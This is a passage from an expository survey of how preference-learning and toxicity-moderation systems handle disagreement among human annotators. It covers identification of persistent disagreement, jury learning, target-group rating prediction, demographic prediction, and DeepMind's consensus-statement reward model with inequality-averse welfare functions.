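In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Manoj Saravanan, Rohit Kumar Salla and Shrikar Reddy Kota study the same problem without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula or any particular groups. They define three quantities for each comparison, two of which are μ and α. The aggregate preference, μ, is the share of people who choose A minus the share who choose B. The non-binary share, α, is the fraction of responses that favour neither, such as "they're equally good" or "I can't say".

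The third quantity, persistent disagreement (τ), measures stable differences between people. If everyone answered the same question many times, with A scored as +1 and B as −1, each person would have an average answer, and τ is the variance of those averages across people. It is zero when everyone has the same average, even if individual answers vary a great deal.

Most preference datasets consist of anonymous forced choices, meaning that annotators must pick a side and the data don't link answers from the same person. The researchers prove that such data identify only μ, even in the most favourable case, where people with no preference choose either side with equal probability. In that case, the non-binary share can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and persistent disagreement anything up to 1 − α − μ².

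If 80% of people choose A, for example, μ is 0.6 and the non-binary share could be as high as 40%. At that upper limit, 60% of people prefer A, and the other 40% have no preference and split evenly when they have to choose. Nobody prefers B, and the apparent 20% minority exists only because the questionnaire forces a choice.

An even split is the clearest case. These three populations produce identical anonymous data:

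| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers on two occasions | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice separates the population with two fixed camps from the others. In general,

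disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so the chance of a mismatch is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person answering twice. Two different people therefore mismatch more often than one person answering twice, by τ/2. With two fixed camps the difference is 50 percentage points, so τ is 1, its maximum.

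Asking the same person twice also distinguishes the three populations that produce the 74% vote share. In all three, two randomly chosen people disagree 38% of the time. But a person asked twice gives different answers 38% of the time in the uniform population, 32% in the population with a 10% minority, and 18% in the one with a 20% minority.

Real people are fairly inconsistent in their own preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, asked 10 participants to repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where the first preference had been slight, they did so in only 17 of 29, which random choice could easily produce, and the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. The sample is tiny, but a developer who treated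 every disagreement in data like these as a conflict between people would probably be counting a lot of ordinary inconsistency. To measure the persistent disagreement between people, the developer would also need to know how often different participants disagreed about the same pairs.

The formula assumes that a person's second answer depends only on their stable tendencies, not on their first answer. Someone who guesses, remembers the guess and repeats it will appear to have a firm preference, so a delay between the two questions helps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota point out that persistent disagreement could also come from annotators who consistently interpret the instructions differently, rather than from different values.

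They tested their method only on synthetic data that followed their assumptions. For each comparison, it had to choose between averaging out noise, personalising the response and asking for more information. With only anonymous choices, it did little better than guessing, but adding repeats and abstentions let it recover all three decisions reliably. However, each comparison had 512 anonymous choices, while MultiPref, the dataset from the previous section, has four annotators per comparison. With so few annotators, a developer could still average the two disagreement rates over a whole dataset to estimate how much disagreement is persistent on average, but this would not show which comparisons it comes from.

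### Letting people decline to choose

Repeating a comparison can't distinguish people whose preferences fluctuate from people who have none, because both answer inconsistently. Letting people abstain separates them by showing how many have no preference. But abstention alone can't distinguish fluctuating preferences from two groups with fixed, opposite preferences, because nobody abstains in either case. The developer needs both tests to measure the shares of people with fixed preferences, fluctuating preferences and no preference.

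Even then, an abstention can be ambiguous. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict. A person may abstain because they have no strong reason to choose either option, as when deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, or because they have strong reasons for both, as when deciding whether to save their mother or 1,000 strangers. The developer can safely pick either option in the first case but not in the second, where it would be better to offer two separate answers.

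People often seem conflicted when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort with choosing, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers about essay deadlines presumably feel less torn, so the interview rates may not apply to them.

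### Linking one person's answers

Asking people the same question again costs money and doesn't show whether the people who disagree on one comparison also disagree on others. Recording who answered which questions can help with both problems. Suppose each annotator makes two comparisons between a long answer and a short one, and each comparison splits 50–50. If everyone chooses at random, a quarter of annotators give each of the four possible combinations of answers. If there are two fixed camps, half choose the long answer both times and half choose the short one both times. With only one comparison per annotator, the two populations can't be distinguished, because both split 50–50.

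Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a more general version of this result. They assume that each person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, with weights that differ between people. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest total utility, but it can't reveal how widely people's utilities are spread, which any rule that accounts for inequality needs. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, and so is a single graded comparison, in which the person also says how strong the preference is.

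The result for total utility depends on the model's assumptions. In the previous section, two populations with identical comparisons had different totals, so no method could find the better response in both. The lesson about linking answers seems more robust, and it's easy to apply, because keeping anonymous annotator codes in a dataset preserves information that would be lost if the answers were shuffled.

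Two populations can have the same vote shares on every pair of options and still rank the options differently. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) compares two populations choosing among options a, b and c. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so all three options have the same Borda count. In the second population, b is everybody's second choice, while a and c are each the last choice of half the people. Somebody looking for a compromise would want to know that, and could find out by asking people to rank all three.

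*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* also recommends rankings. It proves that when each user supplies limited data, rankings of three or more responses can identify users' underlying preferences, but comparisons of two responses can't, even with infinitely many users. This proof must make different assumptions about people's preferences and choices from the proof that two comparisons per person are enough, because otherwise the two results would contradict each other.

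### Real reward models and divided opinion

Even a model that predicted every vote share correctly would lack the information discussed so far. In 2024, ordinary reward models often got vote shares wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and recorded the probability that each model gave to whichever response it scored higher. On contested comparisons, this probability was much further from 50% than it would have been if the models had learned where people disagree.

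| MultiPref comparisons | Trained on majority votes | Trained on every annotator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Annotators diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses | 82.0% | 69.0% |

The models were about as confident when people disagreed as when they agreed, and slightly more confident when the disagreement was strong. Training on every annotator's choice lowered confidence in every category but didn't fix this. On HelpSteer2, the same change produced average confidence of 71.8% when annotators agreed and 67.8% when they diverged, a small difference in the right direction. These averages cover 74 to 298 test comparisons per category and come from eight-billion-parameter models, so they describe a weakness of the standard method at the time and may not hold for the much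 stronger models of 2026.

Developers often use language models to judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and these judges had a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref comparisons on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. An evaluation based on its verdicts would penalise a chatbot for taking one reasonable side of a question that divides people.

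Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tried to find out which group's views a pooled model reflects by giving opinion-survey questions to seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of different demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' match with all respondents in PRISM, an international dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

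How well a model matched a group depended far more on the model than on the group. But when Yang ranked 60 groups from US opinion surveys by how well each model matched them, the rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Groups with more extreme political views tended to rank lower.

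This could mean that the models share a bias towards certain people's opinions. It could also be partly an artefact of the method. A model that gives all the answers similar scores will produce nearly equal percentages, which are a better match for a group whose answers are widely spread than for one whose members mostly agree. People with extreme political views may well mostly agree with each other. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the models with a dummy model that scores every answer equally.

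Yang also used three styles of prompt to tell the models whose perspective to take. The effects were small, and most of the models matched the target groups better without these prompts. This would be expected if the training data never recorded who made each choice, but most of the models date from 2023, and newer ones may respond better to such instructions.

### One person's concern for equality

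Comparisons can also miss something when there is only one person to learn from. Flanigan and Si imagine an automated system that has to allocate two identical goods, one at a time, between Ann and Bob. The person whose preferences it learns mainly wants each of them to get one. The system asks this person whether the first good should go to Ann or Bob.

The answer depends on who will get the second good. If Bob will get it, equality favours giving the first to Ann, and if Ann will get it, equality favours Bob. The question leaves this open, so the two considerations cancel out. The same happens when the system asks about the second good. The person's main concern therefore doesn't affect their choice, and any minor preference decides it.

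Suppose Ann is a relative, and the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and helping family a weight of 0.1. They choose Ann in both comparisons. A system trained on these choices learns to give Ann both goods. On the person's own scale, this outcome is worth 0.1, while giving one good to each is worth 0.95.

More comparisons won't help determine the weight on equality. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this one, any weight from zero up to (but not including) 1 produces the same pattern of choices. A heavier weight on equality reduces the influence of the family preference, which may make the answers less consistent, but the system can't distinguish that inconsistency from ordinary carelessness.

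Comparisons can still mislead when opposing concerns only partly cancel out. Suppose the person instead wants Ann to receive 55% of the goods over time and Bob 45%. Giving Bob everything would be slightly worse than giving Ann everything, so each comparison on its own slightly favors Ann. A system that treats the comparisons as independent will again give Ann both goods, even though splitting them evenly would come very close to the target.

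The cancellation is complete only if the person gives equal weight to every way the other good could be allocated. Somebody who assumed that Bob would get the second good would answer differently. But the underlying difficulty applies to chatbots too, because annotators normally compare two answers to a single prompt. An annotator for the college-application chatbot might care that richer and poorer students get useful advice about equally often across all their conversations, but no single comparison covers that. Flanigan and Si outline a way to ask people for such priorities directly and use them to interpret the comparisons, but they have not yet tested it.

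## Toxic comments: predicting each annotator, then choosing whose ratings count

If a dataset records who gave each rating, a developer can predict each annotator's ratings separately and then decide how much weight each annotator gets. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Jury Learning*, using a public dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five annotators from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as "toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagree on whether it is toxic 35.9% of the time.

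Toxicity classifiers and reward models both turn many people's opinions into one score, though a toxicity classifier judges single comments and a reward model usually learns from comparisons. A standard classifier learns from each comment's average or majority rating, which mostly reflects the largest group of annotators. Jury learning makes the weighting of annotators explicit, and later work has extended the idea to simulated voters on AI behaviour in general.

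### How a simulated jury reaches a verdict

The method has four steps.

1. Model every annotator. A neural network receives the comment, the annotator's identity code and traits such as race, gender and politics, and predicts the rating that this annotator would give. The design comes from recommender systems, which predict what a particular viewer will think of a film.
2. Choose a composition. A moderator fills twelve seats by specifying traits, for example six women and six men. The composition can also depend on the comment's topic.
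3. Sample a jury. The software picks twelve annotators from the dataset who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve predictions.
4. Repeat. The software samples 100 juries with the same composition and takes the median of their averages. If the median is 1 or more, the comment counts as toxic.

This median of means reduces the effect of a few badly predicted jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help much if the predictions for most jurors are wrong in the same direction. A moderator can also use the spread between juries to see whether 51% or 99% of them would call a comment toxic. The software can search for the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

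Suppose a comment insults a small group whose members would rate it 3 on average, while everyone else would rate it 0.8. A 12-person jury with one seat for the group averages (3 + 11 × 0.8)/12 = 0.98, so the comment stays up. With two seats for the group, the average is 1.17, and the comment counts as toxic. The predicted ratings are the same in both cases, so testing their accuracy can't show how many seats the group should have.

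The verdict also depends on the choice to average the ratings. If four jurors rate a comment 4 and the other eight find nothing wrong with it and rate it 0, the average is 1.33 and the comment counts as toxic. When jurors give yes-or-no labels, Gordon and colleagues use a majority vote instead, which would clear this comment.

### How well the predicted jurors match real ones

The researchers compared jury learning with a pooled classifier, which predicts one rating per comment for all annotators. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings.

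| Ratings to predict | Error of pooled classifier | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators in the test set | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Jurors sampled for moderators' chosen juries | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Average rating of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The fourth row comes from a study in which moderators composed their own juries. These juries included more people whose ratings the pooled classifier predicts badly, but jury learning predicted those people's ratings about as accurately as everyone else's. This accuracy matters because choosing jurors would be pointless if the model predicted the same ratings for everyone.

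The last row is the only test of a combined rating. It covers 550 "juries", each made up of ten annotators who happened to rate the same comment and weren't chosen for the group's composition. Jury learning also had an advantage over the pooled classifier because it was given the identities of the ten annotators. The result shows that the average of ten predictions comes fairly close to the average of ten real ratings. It doesn't show that those ten people should decide the comment's rating, or that averaging is the right way to combine their ratings.

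The same row gives a rough idea of how correlated the errors are. If the errors for the ten annotators were independent, averaging would shrink a typical error of 0.61 to about 0.61/√10, or 0.19. Assuming that these comments are about as hard to predict as the rest, the actual figure of 0.27 suggests that the annotators share some of the error, which sampling more juries can't remove.

The model was tested on new comments but not on unseen annotators. Every juror had supplied ratings for training, so this was a test of what Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalisation. That is a reasonable test for software that only picks jurors from its own dataset. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would predict ratings by members of an online community, most of whom have never rated anything for the developer.

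In another experiment, the researchers removed the identity codes and left only the traits. The error rose from 0.61 to 0.81, which erased more than two thirds of the improvement over the pooled classifier. A newcomer with known traits but no rating history would probably be at least that hard to predict. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tested jury learning on both seen and unseen annotators and found that its own newer model did as well or better on both. That comparison doesn't show whether either model predicts newcomers well enough to stand in for them.

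### Sixteen juries and the verdicts they changed

For the moderator study, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit and similar platforms. Each looked at sample comments and composed a twelve-person jury for an imaginary social network, specifying jurors' race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, excluding two whose moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

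The original annotators were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as large a share of non-White people and 31.5 times as large a share of non-binary people. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized the groups the sample comments targeted. On average, a moderator's jury reversed the pooled classifier's verdict on 13.6% of comments. These comments tended to be divisive. Two real annotators disagreed on them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

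Some of those reversals may not be due to the moderators' choices. The pooled classifier weights annotators differently from the moderators' juries, but it also predicts less accurately, so a jury with the dataset's own composition would probably have reversed some of its verdicts too. The researchers could have isolated the effect of composition by running jury learning with the moderators' compositions and with the dataset's, then counting the verdicts that differed.

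Whatever share comes from the jury's composition depends on the moderators' judgement, and the error figures don't measure how good that judgement is. A moderator who filled the jury with people who rarely object to anything could get equally accurate predictions of their ratings, and would leave far more comments up. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and they defend jury learning as a fairer procedure without promising fair outcomes.

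They also recommend publishing each jury's composition so that people can object to it, much as lawyers in US courts can object when the other side removes a juror for an improper reason. This seems like an advantage over a standard classifier, whose weighting depends on who happened to sign up as an annotator. But someone still has to decide who chooses the jury. The 18 moderators who chose juries were all under 35, and 12 were White.

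### Predicting the people a comment targets

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) replace the moderator's choice of jury with a system that works out which group a comment targets and predicts how members of that group would rate it. They argue that a moderator may not recognise whom a comment is aimed at, and may pick jurors who confirm the moderator's own opinion.

The system has two parts, both built from language models. The first takes a comment and a description of an annotator, and predicts that annotator's rating. The description covers demographic traits and answers to a short survey, such as whether the person has been a target of toxic comments. The second part takes only the comment and lists the groups the comment targets. The system then finds annotators who belong to those groups and predicts their ratings.

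Fleisig and colleagues used the same toxicity dataset as the jury learning study. Adding the descriptions reduced the error from 0.88 to 0.69 across all annotators and from 0.89 to 0.73 for members of the targeted group. The error in predicting the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. On comments that the targeted annotators found offensive, where a moderator would most need the prediction, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80 but remained somewhat larger.

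The researchers split their data by comment and reported no test on unseen annotators. Their best model did not use identity codes, but fewer than 9% of the annotator descriptions matched more than one person, so a description could identify an annotator almost as well as a code.

The software can also misidentify the groups a comment targets. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. Since the dataset doesn't record who each comment targets, the error figures cover members of whichever group the software named. If it mistakes an insult to Muslims for an insult to women, it might predict women's ratings perfectly when the moderator needs Muslims' ratings.

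Liberals were the hardest annotators to predict, with an error of 1.24, followed by political independents at 0.83. Transgender people, people with doctorates and people for whom religion was somewhat important came next, all at 0.73. Conservatives were the easiest, at 0.37. It would be odd for a model to do so badly on liberals, who were the largest political group in the jury learning study's test set. The figures are also hard to reconcile. A simple average over the three political groups is 0.81, well above the overall error of 0.69. The paper's text gives an error above 1.24 for all five of the worst groups, but its table gives 1.24 for liberals and lower errors for the other four. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which groups such a system would serve badly.

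### Should targeted people count for more?

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for listening to the targeted group. Its members suffer most of the harm, and they are likely to understand the comment best because they may recognise a coded insult that others miss. A further, practical reason is that random panels often miss small groups. If a group makes up 5% of annotators, a panel of five will include none of its members 77% of the time, so most comments about the group would get no rating from anyone in it.

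The first reason fits the utilitarian rule, but a toxicity rating doesn't measure how much a person stands to lose. One person can find a comment vile and rate it 4 without being hurt by it, while another can be badly hurt by a comment they rate 2. The person who wrote the comment also has something at stake, especially if it was a harmless joke or a quotation, but isn't on the jury.

Somebody also has to decide which targeted groups deserve extra weight. Fleisig and colleagues' software identified racists as one targeted group, and few people would want racists to have extra influence over whether a comment insults racists too harshly. Other comments set two groups against each other, for instance by accusing one of harming the other, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach handles these poorly.

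Members of a group also disagree among themselves, so a rule that counts "the group's view" can overrule a minority inside it. Asking people to label hateful posts about their own community also exposes them repeatedly to slurs and threats, as Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) warn in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They call for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. Predicting the ratings would spare people some of this exposure, but Fleisig and colleagues say predictions should supplement real participation, not replace it.

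The software could avoid several of these problems by using the predictions only to flag comments on which the targeted group's predicted rating differs sharply from the majority's. A human moderator could then look again or ask members of the community. Fleisig and colleagues suggest this use, which needs much less justification than a fixed number of extra seats because a wrong prediction wastes a moderator's time but doesn't decide whether the comment stays up.

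### What demographic traits reveal about an individual

Jury learning and target-group prediction both select people by their traits, so it matters how well those traits predict a person's ratings. Groups differ on average. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), which recruited African American and LGBTQ annotators, found that people tend to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness differed significantly between groups, most of all between age groups. Two people aged 18 to 24 gave one comment mocking autism the maximum rating of 5, while most people over 45 gave it a 1, though one annotator in their fifties also gave it a 5.

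Inferring an individual's opinion from the group average is known as the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether traits help when a model already has a person's past ratings. They gave each of 5,002 annotators from the same toxicity dataset a separate output layer in a neural network, then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. None of these shared layers produced a significant improvement, and assigning people to groups at random worked about as well. For female annotators, the model scored 62.23 on a 100-point accuracy measure without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones.

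Traits might still help predict the ratings of unseen annotators, who have no past ratings to learn from. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 2,614 annotators and five tasks, including judging offensive comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model with the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model, and gave it either the text alone or the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education. The traits improved predictions for annotators in the training data, though identity codes improved them much more. For unseen annotators, adding the traits barely improved predictions over the text alone.

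The researchers traced the discrepancy to people with unusual profiles. Most of the gain for known annotators came from those with a combination of traits that nobody else in the test set shared, and the gain was small for people with common combinations. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals by their profiles, without learning much about how traits such as age affect ratings. Only the test on new people exposed this, because in an ordinary test on new comments the model can still recognise the people rating them.

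This raises doubts about how much of the improvement in *When the Majority is Wrong* came from the traits themselves, since over 90% of its descriptions were unique. But the descriptions probably did more than serve as name tags. A simpler version used only race, social media habits and whether the annotator thought toxic posts were a problem. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of answers, yet the error was still 0.79, the same as with all the demographic traits. Attitudes may simply be more informative than demographics. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) also found that demographics added little once a model had an annotator's survey answers.

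A person's own writing may predict their judgments even better. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour from the users' statements about themselves. Demographic statements were the most useful kind, but five of a user's earlier comments on similar topics were more useful.

A jury's demographic composition can change its verdict even when group membership barely helps predict individual ratings. Wang and colleagues divide a person's judgment of a text into a baseline for the text, a shift for the person's demographic group, and further individual variation. Suppose two equally large groups rate a comment 0.8 and 1.1 on average, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Group membership then explains only about 2% of the variation in ratings. But if the cutoff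 for toxicity lies between the two averages, a jury from the first group would on average clear the comment, and a jury from the second would call it toxic.

The averages of individual twelve-person juries would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, nearly as large as the gap between the groups. A single jury could therefore easily misrepresent its group, which is a good reason to sample 100 of them. For the same reason, one juror is a poor guide to what their group thinks, so a seat for a "representative" means little unless the software averages over many people who could fill it.

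### Majority votes between "hateful" and "offensive"

Modelling annotators separately doesn't protect a minority if the developer then averages everyone's ratings with equal weight. Muhumuza and colleagues encountered this problem with HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and a majority vote usually decides the final label. Of the 950 test posts on which annotators disagreed, 405 (42.6%) were disputed only over whether they were hateful or offensive. On a platform that removes hateful posts but leaves offensive ones up, the vote would decide whether each of those posts stayed up.

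Most of these disputes don't seem to come from carelessness. The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the highlights overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels (0.586 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) as between those who chose the same label (0.568). People apparently read the same words but judged them differently. The study had three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, so we can't tell from it whether the reasons were cultural or personal.

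Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of the language model BERT. One predicted the majority label, one predicted the share of votes for each label, and one had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs. The majority-label version correctly labeled 80.1% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 57.9% of contested posts, and the vote-share version scored almost exactly the same. The per-annotator version did better on agreed posts (82.6%) but worse on contested ones (54.5%). It was right on only 24.5% of the contested posts whose final label was "offensive".

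The researchers take these results as evidence that better training can't recover what a majority vote discards. But a prediction counts as correct here if it matches the majority's label, so higher accuracy on contested posts would not have meant better treatment of the minority. The gap of over 20 percentage points does show that contested posts are hard to predict, which is expected when a single changed vote can reverse the label.

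All three models sided with the majority on about 70% of contested posts, which is the more relevant result. The researchers plausibly suggest that the third model did so because it averages its separate outputs equally, which can let the majority outweigh minority opinions even if the outputs have captured them. Jury learning would allow a different weighting, but the researchers could not try it because HateXplain has no data on annotators' traits.

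The third model was at least less confident when it got one of the hateful-or-offensive disputes wrong, with an average confidence of 49.5%, compared with 71.0% for the model trained on majority labels. A platform could send low-confidence posts to human moderators, which would be safer than treating a disputed label as fact.

### Less toxic chatbots and fair treatment

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters affect a trained chatbot. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs, and raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the pairs. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings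 using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a chatbot towards preferred answers without a separate reward model.

They prepared the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of disagreement | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
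| Use the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains valuable information about safety. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though it also hides disagreement. Unlike a majority vote, an average lets a strong minority opinion change the result, so the benefit may come from giving every rating some influence rather than from preserving the disagreement.

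The amount of training data also differed. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 labels, while a majority vote gave at most one per answer, and there were probably only about 260 unanimous cases. This difference could explain much of the poor result in the last row, but it is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both give one label per answer.

Lower toxicity would not show that the raters were treated fairly, even if the data had been equal. The researchers decided in advance that less toxicity was better, and the table shows how far each method reduced it. Suppose most raters call a blunt answer toxic and a minority likes its honesty. Giving the minority more influence might be fairer to them, but it would raise the toxicity score. A chatbot that politely refused every request would score very well while ignoring what nearly all the raters wanted.

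The same study's comparison of demographic groups shows the problem more clearly. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving an answer a higher rating for emotional awareness. When the researchers trained separate models on each group's ratings, GPT-4o-mini judged answers from the models trained on White participants' ratings to be emotionally aware 4.6 percentage points more often. Ali and colleagues describe this as an improvement, which it is by GPT-4o-mini's standard. But Black participants may have had a different and equally reasonable idea of what an emotionally aware answer sounds like. If so, a model that learned their idea well would score lower.

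The researchers checked the automated scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. That supports using GPT-4o-mini in place of those experts, but not in place of the 1,095 participants. To find out whether keeping disagreement treats people more fairly, the researchers would have to show the new chatbots' answers to the participants and compare how satisfied those in the minority were with each method.

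## Consensus statements: predicting new participants' agreement, then asking them

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked participants what they thought of the combined result, which none of the toxicity studies did. Their team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system that reads a small group's opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and writes a statement that the group might accept. The system predicts how much each member will agree with each of several drafts, then chooses a draft by combining the predictions for the whole group, so nobody has to choose a jury. The members then see the chosen draft and rate it.

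### From one person's opinion to a group score

The participants, all in the UK, worked online in groups of four or five. Each wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model with 70 billion parameters then generated 16 drafts of a consensus statement from the question and the opinions.

A separate reward model scored every draft for every participant. It took the question, the draft and that participant's opinion as input, so the same draft could score high for one participant and low for another. Earlier participants had rated six statements per question on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers turned these ratings into comparisons and trained the model to predict which of two statements a person would rate higher.

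A social welfare function then combined the scores u₁ to uₙ of the n group members into one number:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α, called inequality aversion, controls how much extra weight low scores get. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian rule. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, its limit is the nth root of the product of all n scores, which is the Nash rule. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches the worst-off rule, which counts only the lowest score.

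Suppose the predicted scores of four people are 7, 7, 7 and 2 for statement X, and 5 each for statement Y.

| α | Welfare of X | Welfare of Y | Statement chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 5.75 | 5 | X |
| 1 (Nash) | 5.12 | 5 | X |
| 2 | 4.31 | 5 | Y |
| Infinite (worst-off) | 2 | 5 | Y |

The predictions are the same in every row, so the developer can't choose α by testing their accuracy. Changing α doesn't require retraining, because the system applies the formula only after the reward model has scored the drafts. Bakker and colleagues used the utilitarian rule in their main experiments.

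### New people and new questions

Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, so the reward model had to predict the preferences of people whose ratings were not in its training data. Barreto and colleagues would call this inter-user generalisation. The researchers also held out 300 questions on topics that appeared in training and 302 on topics that did not.

The task was in one respect easier than predicting an unseen annotator usually is, because each person had just written a paragraph about the question. Someone's paragraph on speed limits is much better evidence of their view on speed limits than their age or education is. All the participants also came from a single crowdsourcing platform, so the "unseen" participants were new people from the same pool as the others.

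The paper's appendix compares the reward model's pairwise accuracy with that of six simple methods, such as always choosing the longer statement or the one that shares the most words with the person's opinion. The reward model was more accurate than all six, and a second round of training added about one percentage point. But the appendix shows the accuracy only in a bar chart, without exact figures, and interpreting the chart requires knowing which people and comparisons the researchers filtered out.

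Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings didn't match closely enough. This removed 33% of the 1,524 people in the training data and 31% of the 1,687 in the evaluation data. The accuracy results therefore probably describe the more consistent two thirds of participants, who should be easier to predict. If the model were right 75% of the time for them and 55% of the time for everyone else, its accuracy over all participants would be about 69%.

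The filter may also have removed some attentive people. It required a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6. This statistic compares the observed mismatch between two sets of ratings with the mismatch that chance would produce. Someone whose ratings shifted by one point on half of the statements would have a kappa of about 0.78 and pass if they used all seven points of the scale equally often, but would have a kappa of 0 and fail if they used only 5 and 6, equally often. People who mildly agree with nearly everything could therefore drop out of the data, even though their views matter a great deal to a search for consensus.

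The second filter removed a pair of statements from the reward model's training data if the person rating them had scored them one point or less apart. Someone who rates six statements 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 3 produces 15 pairs, of which four are ties and six differ by one point. The remaining five pairs all involve the statement rated 3. The model learns which statement this person disliked, but nothing about their milder preferences among the other five.

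The accuracy test excluded only exact ties and would include 11 of those 15 pairs, so this second filter did not make the test easier. Bakker and colleagues found that the stricter training filter improved performance even on such a test. Still, many comparisons in a pairwise test are easy ones between a good statement and a bad one. To find the best of 16 drafts, the model often has to choose among several good ones, and overall accuracy may overstate how well it does that.

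### What the groups thought of the statements

Bakker and colleagues measured the combined effect of the reward model and the welfare function by comparing two versions of the system. Both used the same fine-tuned language model, but one showed the group a single draft at random, while the other chose the best of 16 drafts, a step called reranking.

Reranking modestly increased participants' agreement with the statements. It raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 13% on familiar topics and about 30% on new ones. The earlier step of fine-tuning the language model on well-written statements had raised those odds by about 49% on familiar topics, compared with giving an ordinary model a few examples.

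On questions that initially divided the group, the researchers also checked how often a statement reduced the division and how often everyone in the group supported it.

| System | Statements less divisive than the original proposal | Questions on which some statement won unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with reranking | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, without reranking | 58.8% | 31.9% |
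| Prompted with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

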